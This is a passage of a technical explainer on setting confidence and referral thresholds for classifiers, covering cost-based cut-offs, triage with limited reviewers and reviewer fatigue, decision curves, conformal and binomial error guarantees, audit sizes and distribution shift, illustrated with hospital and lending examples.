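The likelihood ratio in the last column is how many times more common a signal value is among errors than among correct labels. The cut-off should be where this ratio makes q equal to 2%. Only a strong signal justifies an alarm when errors are rare, but if 5% of the labels are wrong, staff should review every case unless the signal is reassuring. A cut-off that suits a hospital in a normal month can therefore be too strict after a faulty analyser raises the error rate, and too loose after the repair.

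To choose a cut-off, the hospital should compare 2% with how often the alarms just above the cut-off are right. The positive predictive value is an average over all alarms, so strong signals can keep it at 14% while the weakest alarms are right less than 1% of the time.

Event alarms also need a cut-off that reflects the consequences of missed events and false alarms. The model in *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) raises an alarm for 26.6% of deteriorations, and a quarter of its alarms are correct.

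The paper sets the alarm threshold at 0.47 because that maximizes F1, which ignores the consequences of misses and false alarms. Muric and Minton explain that, for a calibrated model, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1, which here would be about 0.13. The much higher threshold suggests that the model's scores overstate the risk, so a hospital would need to recalibrate them before using a limit such as R/M.

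### When staff time runs out

The rules so far assume that staff can carry out every review worth its cost. On a night shift, the number of reviews may be fixed, so the hospital has to decide which cases to review first.

Ranking cases by uncertainty puts a patient with a 50% risk at the top. But with M = 100 and F = 10, reviewing that patient averts an expected loss of only 5, because the hospital would otherwise treat the patient and risk one unnecessary treatment. Reviewing a patient with a 9% risk averts an expected loss of 9. Reviewing a patient with a 5% risk averts 5, the same as for the patient with a 50% risk, although the model's confidence is 0.95 at a 5% risk and only 0.50 at a 50% risk.

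If some reviews take longer than others, staff should start with the cases where review prevents the most loss per minute. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) makes a similar argument about checking AI-generated answers. Its score combines the probability of an error, its severity, the cost of the review and the reviewer's ability to correct the error. Reviewing even a likely error wastes time if the reviewer cannot correct it.

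*Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) proves that the best rule for a fixed number of referrals ranks cases by how much the model's expected error exceeds the human's. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) found that referring cases by the model's uncertainty alone beat both full automation and human work alone, but that separate predictions of algorithm and human error gave larger gains. These separate predictions are essential for confident errors, because ranking by uncertainty puts those cases last for review.

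A busy period also raises the cost of a review, because other cases have to wait. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes this delay in the calculation and finds that the scarcer reviewers' time is, the more likely an error has to be before a review is worthwhile. If delays raise R from 2 to 5 in the hospital example, the referral range narrows from 2%–80% to 5%–50%. The hospital could widen the range again when reviewers are less busy.

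An alternative is to limit the number of alerts directly. *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden* (2026) tested alerts for low blood pressure during surgery. For each alert rule, it chose the threshold that caught the most episodes while allowing at most 0.10, 0.25 or 0.50 false alerts per hour. This avoids explicitly weighing missed episodes against false alerts, but choosing 0.50 over 0.10 still means deciding that the extra episodes caught are worth one more false alert every two and a half hours.

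Flagging a fixed share of cases also controls the workload. *Calibrated early-warning models with fairness auditing and selective prediction* (Wu, Duan and Luo, 2026) compares abstention with a "top x%" rule for students at risk of dropping a course. The rule sent help to the students with the highest predicted risk and kept the number of contacts constant. With this kind of rule, the share of correct alerts varies with the underlying risk, so a hospital that always checks its top 5% will do many unnecessary checks when few patients are at high risk and miss patients when many are.

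Matching the number of alarms to review capacity is not always best, either. In *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) consider staff who act on only some alarms and also check some patients who have no alarm. In their example, the algorithm perfectly ranks 100 patients whose risks are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Staff would check 60% of flagged patients and 10% of the others, but they have time for only 20 checks, which go to patients in the queue at random.

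Flagging the top 10 patients leads to 15 checks, which leaves 5 of the 20 places unused, and finds about 9.8 sick patients. Flagging the top 20 fills all 20 places and finds 14.0. Flagging the top 30 creates a queue of 25 but finds slightly more, 14.2, because flagged patients take places from low-risk patients whom staff would have checked anyway. Flagging the top 40 finds 14.0 again. Chan and colleagues prove that the best threshold is always the lower of the threshold that just fills the available places and the threshold that maximises the average risk of the patients in the queue.

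They then simulated a physician assistant covering 200 patients, using sepsis data from eight New York hospitals. With fixed thresholds, the assistant found up to 40% fewer sepsis patients than with the best threshold for the staff time available. When the assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients, they found up to 22.8% more sepsis patients using a model with an AUC of 0.806 than using Epic's, which had an AUC of 0.826. This can happen because AUC measures performance across all thresholds, while a short-staffed hospital uses only the highest ones.

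The response rates in this simulation came from discussions with a clinician and stay constant however many alarms go off. Because alarm fatigue lowers response rates, this assumption probably makes lower thresholds look better than they are.

Reviewers may also differ in skill and in how many cases they can handle. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and Jesus, 2024) presents a method that predicts which fraud analysts are likely to misjudge each case, then assigns cases to minimise the total cost without exceeding anyone's workload limit. The method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average in tests with simulated analysts.

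### When more alarms catch fewer errors

In the earlier sepsis example, a lower cut-off helped fewer patients because staff ignored more alarms. A lower cut-off can also reduce the number of errors caught by tiring reviewers. Suppose a reviewer gets 50 alarms per shift, 10 of which flag real errors, and catches 9 of those errors. With a lower cut-off, the reviewer gets 100 alarms, 14 of which flag real errors. If the extra work reduces the catch rate from 90% to 60%, the reviewer catches only 8.4 errors on average.

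Each extra alarm looked worthwhile by itself, because 4 of the 50 (8%) were right and the cut-off was only 2%. The rule q > R/A fails here because it leaves out the effect of each new alarm on all the others. The reviewer would have to catch at least 64% of the flagged errors to catch as many as before. The 50 extra reviews also cost as much as one missed case, so the catch rate would have to stay above 71% for the extra alarms to be worthwhile.

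Evidence on how quickly reviewers tire is limited. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. With the hospital's costs, and if the radiologists missed no cancers, that drop would raise the lower referral limit from 3.7% to 4.7%.

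Mou and colleagues propose a system that tracks each reviewer's recent results and refers a case only when the reviewer is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. This protects patients from a tired reviewer's mistakes, but it does not catch the classifier's confident errors. If the classifier's confidence is 99.5%, the system will not refer the case even to a well-rested reviewer with 95% accuracy.

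In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) instead model a reviewer's accuracy as a curve that rises as the reviewer warms up, then falls as cases accumulate. In one of their examples, accuracy starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and drops towards 50%. Their system tracked the reviewer's workload and was more accurate than systems that assumed constant performance. The reviewers in these tests were simulated, so a hospital would still have to measure its own reviewers' curve, for example by mixing cases with known answers into the queue at different times of day.

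### Disputed costs and decision curves

All of these calculations need costs, but nobody can say exactly how much worse a missed case of sepsis is than an unnecessary course of antibiotics. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper about radiotherapy, describes such gains and losses as unknown in most applications and impossible to measure.

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, reply that nobody can use a model for decisions without some view of these costs. If a model puts a patient's risk of cancer at 40% and no one can say whether that is high or low, the prediction is useless. Any threshold implies a ratio of costs. A doctor who orders a biopsy at a risk of 10% or more is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds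 at 10% are 1 to 9. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* explains that the ratio at 20% is four to one.

Decision curve analysis makes use of this link. For each threshold pₜ, it calculates a net benefit, in which false positives count against true positives at the rate implied by the threshold:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × pₜ/(1 − pₜ)

Vickers and colleagues describe a test for aggressive prostate cancer with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%, used where the prevalence is 10%. At a threshold of 10%, the test's net benefit is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03, equivalent to finding three cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies, while biopsying everyone has a net benefit of zero. At a threshold of 5%, the net benefit is 0.035 for the test and 0.053 for biopsying everyone, so biopsying everyone is better for doctors who worry more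 about missed cancers. Plotting net benefit over a range of thresholds shows which strategy is best for which preferences.

By the same approach, the alarm with 80 correct alerts out of 575 is better than no alarm if the loss averted is more than 7 times the cost of a review. It is also better than reviewing all 10,000 cases unless the loss is more than about 470 times that cost. People who disagree about whether a miss is 30 or 200 times as bad as a review can therefore agree to use the alarm.

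Researchers often report results at several thresholds. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* gives the consequences per 1,000 patients at five risk thresholds from 5% to 30%, so that cardiologists can apply their own judgement. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) offers a way to average net benefit over a plausible range of thresholds. Averaging makes models easier to compare, but it can hide the fact that a strategy is much worse at one end of the range.

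Sometimes the decision does depend on the costs. If 3% of the low-score band are hidden high-risk patients, the average risk is about 2.3%. With reviews still costing 2, the hospital should refer the band if a miss costs more than about 88 and accept it otherwise. A hospital that estimates the cost of a miss at between 50 and 200 cannot decide by calculation alone, and it may find it easier to improve its estimate of the hidden share than to agree on the cost.

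Vickers and colleagues also warn that a decision curve depends on calibration. If someone divided all of a model's predictions by ten, the AUC would stay the same, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would hear that his risk was 4% and might refuse a biopsy. A decision curve calculated from outcomes would show that harm, but not errors on cases with unknown outcomes, such as applicants whom a lender refused.

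For refused applicants, the dispute is also about whose costs count. Suppose a default costs a lender $4,000, a wrong refusal costs it $400 in lost profit, and a review costs $40. The lender should then refer applicants with a default risk between 1% and 90% for review and automatically refuse those above 90%. If a wrong refusal also costs the applicant $1,600, counting that loss raises F, the total cost of a wrong refusal, to $2,000 and the upper limit to 98%. An applicant with a predicted risk of 95% gets a review only if the lender counts the applicant's loss.

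## Setting thresholds with statistical guarantees and audits

A cut-off calculated from costs depends on accurate error probabilities. A lender or hospital can reduce this dependence by choosing its confidence threshold on labelled cases held out from training. It counts the errors among cases with confidence above each possible threshold, then picks a threshold where the selective risk is very probably below a target. This guarantee requires no assumption about the model's quality, but it covers only new cases from the same distribution as the held-out ones.

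### From held-out cases to a threshold

The user fixes two numbers in advance: the highest acceptable selective risk, and a small probability δ that the procedure returns a threshold that exceeds it. Suppose a threshold accepts n held-out cases and k of them are wrong. The observed rate k/n may be low by luck, so the procedure uses an upper bound b, the error rate at which k or fewer errors would occur with a probability of only δ:

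Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed from j = 0 to k

If the true error rate at that threshold is above the target, the bound b falls below the target with probability at most δ. According to Geifman and El-Yaniv, no tighter bound is possible in this setting.

The next step is to search for the loosest threshold that passes. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) describes a scan that starts with a strict threshold and loosens it step by step. The scan stops the first time the bound exceeds the target and keeps the last threshold that passed. The table shows this scan on the earlier 10,000-case example, treated as a held-out set, with δ = 5%.

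| Coverage | Errors | Upper bound | Errors with the overconfident group | Upper bound with the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 of 2,000 | 1.4% | 197 of 2,000 | 11.0% |
| 70% | 204 of 7,000 | 3.3% | 381 of 7,000 | 5.9% |
| 90% | 444 of 9,000 | 5.3% | 621 of 9,000 | 7.4% |

Without the group, a target of 4% allows 70% coverage but not 90%. If errors are spread evenly within each band, a scan in smaller steps would stop at about 76% coverage.

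The stopping rule matters because testing many thresholds makes it more likely that an unsafe one will pass by luck. Under this rule, the scan can return an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one it tests passes, which has a probability of at most δ. The scan also has to start at a threshold that accepts enough cases, because with 10 accepted cases and no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is still 26%.

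Geifman and El-Yaniv instead use a binary search, which jumps between thresholds and so has to divide δ among its steps. With 5,000 held-out cases, the search has 13 steps, and each gets δ/13. They tested it with δ = 0.1% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. For a target error rate of 1%, the system answered 79% of new photographs and was wrong on 0.92% of those it answered. On the harder CIFAR-100, with a target of 2%, it answered only 21%.

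### When the held-out cases contain confident errors

Confident errors in the held-out data reduce the coverage the procedure allows. Suppose the overconfident group has 60 members instead of 300, still with 60% of their labels wrong. The top band then has about 55 errors and meets the 4% target, but the scan stops at about 72% coverage instead of 76%. With all 300 members, the bound is 11.0% at the first threshold, so the scan stops there and the bank gets no valid threshold.

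That refusal is correct for a target of 4%, because none of the thresholds in the table meets it. For a target of 6%, the scan would still fail at its first step, even though 70% coverage would pass with a bound of 5.9%. The bank could start the scan at 70% coverage, as long as it chose that starting point before looking at the labels.

The outcome can be worse if the held-out cases predate the employer's closure. The bank then certifies 70% coverage with a 3.3% bound on selective risk, but the selective risk on new applicants is 5.4%. The bank calculated the bound correctly, but the held-out data included nobody from the group after the closure. A larger sample of old cases would make the bank more confident in the bound without making it correct for new applicants.

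The bound counts only errors that someone can observe. Errors can go unobserved because the labels are wrong, as when no one recorded a patient's sepsis, or because the lender refused the applicants and has no outcomes for them. The bound also assumes that cases are independent, but several images of one patient are not.

### Learn then Test and conformal risk control

The scan is a special case of the Learn then Test framework. For each candidate threshold, the framework tests the hypothesis that the risk is above the target, and it corrects for the number of tests. The chosen threshold then keeps the risk within the target with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If 1,000 hospitals each chose a threshold this way with δ = 5%, on average at most 50 would end up above their target.

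Conformal risk control promises something weaker, that the expected loss is within the target when averaged over possible held-out sets and new cases. One hospital's threshold can therefore be too loose if another's would have been stricter. For a loss between 0 and 1, a target α and n held-out cases, it picks the least cautious threshold at which the observed loss is no more than:

α − (1 − α)/n

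With α = 10% and 1,000 cases, this limit is 9.91%. The correction is small because it controls only the average error rate. Angelopoulos and Bates show that, for a related method with the same target and sample size, the actual error rate typically lies between 8% and 12%, depending on which cases are in the held-out set.

Conformal risk control also requires a loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. Selective risk doesn't meet this requirement, because a stricter threshold can raise it. The share of all cases that are confident errors does, but it can be low even when many of the system's answers are wrong. In the 10,000-case example with the overconfident group, 20% coverage leaves 197 confident errors. That is 1.97% of all cases, which satisfies a 2% target, even though nearly one in ten of the system's answers is wrong.

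Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a stated probability. A set with both "sepsis" and "no sepsis" always contains the true label, and a hospital could treat it as an abstention. But if 95% of the sets contain the true label and half the patients get both labels, all the errors fall on the other half, so one in ten of the single labels is wrong.

### Averages that hide a class or a group

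Selective risk can be 5% even if the classifier is wrong about every member of a group that makes up 5% of accepted cases. At 70% coverage in the table, the bank could certify a risk below 6% while the classifier was wrong about 180 of the 300 people in the overconfident group.

Angelopoulos and Bates recommend running a conformal procedure separately for each group that matters, so that each group gets its own threshold and guarantee. This works only for groups that someone has identified and that have enough labelled cases.

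Guarantees for each true class are harder, because the system does not know the class when it decides. Lin, Glass and colleagues tackled this in *SCRIB* for medical data, including recordings of brain activity that a model sorts into five sleep stages. When they held only the overall risk to 5%, the error rate was extremely high for N1, a stage hard to recognise but clinically important.

SCRIB gives each class its own threshold and lists every class whose score passes its threshold. It accepts a prediction only if the list has exactly one class. To set the thresholds, it searches for values that leave few cases ambiguous, with a heavy penalty when any class's risk exceeds its target. The excess in the table is how far each class's risk was above its target, in percentage points, averaged over all classes. Classes that met their target count as zero.

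| Data | Target per class | Excess with one threshold for overall risk | Excess with SCRIB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| Sleep recordings (ISRUC) | 10% | 8.6 | 1.8 |
| Sleep recordings (Sleep-EDF) | 10% | 16.9 | 0.9 |
| Heart recordings | 15% | 46.2 | 0.9 |

The single threshold was set with Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, which controls only overall risk, so it was bound to do worse on this measure. Still, the results show how poorly a threshold can do on it while meeting an overall target.

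SCRIB comes close to its targets but does not guarantee them. Lin and colleagues note that a strict bound would need another held-out set, because the threshold search has already used the first. Small classes also make a tight bound difficult. The X-ray data left only 34 COVID-19 images for choosing and testing the thresholds. If half of them were used for testing and all 17 were classified correctly, the upper bound on the error rate would still be 16%.

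### Separate limits for defaulters and repayers

Rava and Gang's *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) does offer a guarantee for both classes of a two-class problem. Its method, mentioned earlier as a way to limit wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals separately, labels cases at the two ends of a score and leaves the middle undecided. Among the members of each class who get a decision, it limits the share who are labelled wrongly.

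The method tries every pair of cut-offs on held-out cases and keeps those for which both classes pass a statistical test. It then combines the pairs it kept into the rule that decides the most cases. A single probability calculation for each class covers the whole search, so the test does not become stricter as the number of pairs grows.

Rava and Gang tested it on 30,000 credit-card clients in Taiwan, 6,636 of whom defaulted the following month. They randomly split the clients 1,000 times into equal sets for training, choosing cut-offs and testing. With a 15% error target for both classes and δ = 5%, the 95th percentile of the test error was 14.1% for repayers and 13.9% for defaulters.

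To meet its target, the rule left 87.6% of clients undecided on average, and a lender would still have to review them. Looser targets reduced the number of reviews considerably.

| Target for both errors | Clients left undecided |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% |
| 15% | 87.6% |
| 20% | 58.7% |
| 25% | 36.8% |
| 30% | 13.5% |

A version of Learn then Test that tried pairs of cut-offs in a fixed order found no valid rule in any of the 1,000 splits, at any target from 15% to 30%, because the first pair failed every time and ended the search. The order came from the training data, where the flexible models looked better than they were. The splits were random, so the clients in all three sets came from the same period and the experiment does not test the method under distribution shift.

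Even when the error rate within each class is limited, a label can be wrong more often than that limit. Suppose the rule classifies 1,000 people, 780 repayers and 220 defaulters, and mislabels 15% of each group. Of the 696 people it labels "will repay", 33 (4.7%) default. Of the 304 it labels "will default", 117 (38%) would have repaid. A lender that refuses people labeled "will default" therefore needs a separate limit on how often that label is wrong.

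### How many cases to check

An audit can test the threshold once the system is running. Staff take a random sample of accepted predictions and establish the right answers independently. If they find no errors in n cases, the upper bound on the error rate is 1 − δ^(1/n), with confidence 1 − δ. Certifying an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence therefore requires 299 error-free cases, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05. If the plan allows one error, the sample must have 473 cases, and if it allows two, 628.

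Staff have to choose the audit plan before they start. Suppose they check 299 cases and, whenever they find one error, continue to 473 in the hope of finding no more. A system with an error rate of exactly 1% would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

A good system can also fail an audit that allows no errors. If its true error rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of passing an audit of 299 cases. A hospital that wants a reasonable chance of passing needs either a larger audit that allows some errors or a system with an error rate far below the limit.

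A random audit can easily miss a small group. If a group makes up 0.5% of accepted cases, a sample of 300 contains 1.5 of its members on average and has a 22% chance (0.995³⁰⁰) of containing none. The members it does contain may have correct predictions, so even if 60% of the group's predictions are wrong, the audit has a 41% chance of finding none of those errors. The sample needs 598 cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one member.

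A stratified audit divides the accepted cases into groups and takes a random sample from each. Suppose staff check 60 cases from the small group and 240 from the rest, and find 36 errors and 2 errors respectively. The problem is obvious, although the audit is no larger than before. To estimate the overall error rate, they have to weight each group by its share of accepted cases:

0.005 × 36/60 + 0.995 × 2/240 = 1.1%

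Dividing all 38 errors by 300 would give 12.7%, which is far too high because the audit deliberately oversampled the small group.

Certifying each group separately with a 1% limit takes at least 299 checks per group, or 2,990 for ten groups, even if there are no errors. A 5% limit takes at least 59 per group. Rava and Gang's guarantee has a similar minimum of 366 held-out cases from each class when δ = 5% is shared between the two classes and each has a 1% limit. If 2% of borrowers default, a lender would need about 18,300 loans to obtain 366 defaulters.

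Stratifying also requires staff to guess where errors might be. They can define strata by loan type, ward or supplier, or by a second signal such as distance from familiar cases. The audit still needs a random part because only that part covers groups nobody thought of.

### When new cases differ from old ones

Distribution shift removes the basis for all the standard guarantees above, including those for separate groups, except that Rava and Gang's still holds under label shift. If the only change is that defaults become more common, the error rate within each class stays the same. The overall selective risk can still rise. If the system is wrong on 15% of the defaulters it classifies and 5% of the repayers, its risk is 6% when 10% of the borrowers it classifies default and 8% when 30% do. A recession that causes defaults among people with unremarkable credit files would break the guarantee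 for each class as well.

Weighting the held-out cases can correct for covariate shift, a change only in the mix of cases. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a model that predicts diseases from MRI scans. Its held-out set is half infants and half adults, but only 5% of patients are infants. Each infant gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and each adult a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. With these weights, conformal prediction regains its guarantee. The binomial bound cannot use these weights directly because it treats every case as an equally weighted trial.

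Weighting reduces precision. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. For 500 infants and 500 adults, it is 1,000²/1,810, or about 552 cases. Weighting also cannot help with a kind of patient who is missing from the held-out set. And it works only if the hospital knows the new mix of patients and the relationship between record and outcome has stayed the same.

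For gradual change, a simpler option is to use only recent cases. Angelopoulos and Bates tested this on temperature forecasts, using a moving window. After an abrupt change in the data, the windowed method soon returned to its target, while the method that used all past data did worse. They had no formal guarantee for this result, because nobody could measure how far the distribution had moved. The hospital also has to choose a window length, since a shorter window reflects current conditions better but contains fewer cases, which makes estimates less precise.

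An online rule can adjust the confidence threshold after every case, raising it by γ(1 − α) when an accepted prediction is wrong and lowering it by γα otherwise, where γ is a small step size. Each confident error raises the threshold, and once the threshold exceeds the highest possible score, the system abstains on every case. Over a long period, confident errors therefore cannot make up much more than a share α of all cases, however the data change.

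The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so it allows a bad month followed by a good one and doesn't apply to each group separately. Like any confidence threshold, the rule withholds the least confident predictions first, so it reaches an overconfident group at the top of the ranking last. It also assumes that the true outcome of each accepted case is known before the next decision.

### Waiting for loans to default

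Loans violate that last assumption most clearly. Suppose a lender approves 1,000 loans a month and counts defaults within 12 months, and in January the default rate on new loans doubles from 2% to 4%. The lender will not have complete outcomes for the January loans until the end of the following January, so a moving window of completed loans would contain no evidence of the change before then. In the first 12 months, the lender will have made 12,000 loans at the higher risk, which will lead to about 240 extra defaults.

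Counting early defaults can shorten the delay. If a quarter of defaults occur within three months, the lender expects 5 early defaults per 1,000 loans at the old rate and 10 at the new one. Ten or more would occur about 3% of the time at the old rate, so one month's loans are weak evidence. By the end of June, the January, February and March loans have all reached three months. At the new rate, they should show about 30 early defaults instead of 15. If borrowers defaulted independently, the old rate would produce that many less than once in a thousand times.

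The lender has to compare loans of the same age. If it divides all defaults so far by all loans made, rapid growth in lending will make the default rate look low because many of the loans will be too new to have defaulted. It also has to check that the share of eventual defaults that happen early hasn't changed, since a payment holiday, for example, can postpone early defaults.

Hospitals can usually learn more quickly, because a chart review can settle a case within weeks. But frequent checks raise the chance of a false alarm. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated every month, has a 46% chance of giving at least one false alarm in a year. For the same reason, a hospital that wants 95% confidence in all 12 monthly certificates together has to divide δ by 12, so each audit requires 546 cases without an error instead of 299.

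Even with regular audits, a moderate rise in the error rate can take a long time to detect. Suppose the bank with a 4% target checks 300 accepted cases a month and suspends automatic decisions if it finds 23 or more errors. At a true error rate of 4%, it would suspend them wrongly in about 3% of years. If the overconfident group raises the error rate to 5.4%, the bank would find about 16 errors in an average month, and the chance of finding 23 or more would be about 6% in any month. The bank would have only about an even chance of detecting the rise within a year.

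### Setting, testing and revising the threshold

A lender or hospital could combine these methods as follows.

1. Before looking at any results, define an error, the period in which it counts, and the groups that need their own limits. Set the target from the costs of errors and reviews, and choose δ.
2. Split the data by date, with all records of one person on the same side. Train on the oldest cases, choose the threshold on later ones, and keep the most recent for a final test. Random splits would hide any change over time.
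3. Scan the thresholds, and accept one only if every class and group passes at that threshold. A stricter threshold is not automatically safer for each group, so the scan has to test them all at every step.
4. If nothing passes, refer the cases in the failing group, improve the ranking with a second signal, or accept a higher target openly. Test the new system on fresh cases, because repeated attempts on the same held-out set make a lucky pass more likely.
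5. Run the chosen threshold on current cases without acting on its output. Compare the referral rate with the planned one, and check a sample of the confident predictions, including some that would have led to refusals.
6. After launch, audit a random sample and a stratified sample on a fixed schedule. Write down in advance how many errors will suspend automatic decisions, and track early outcomes by the age of the loan or the date of admission.
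7. When staff learn of a specific cause, such as a faulty analyser or a closed employer, refer the affected cases immediately without waiting for the next audit. Then collect labelled cases from the new conditions and repeat the scan before returning those cases to the automatic stream.
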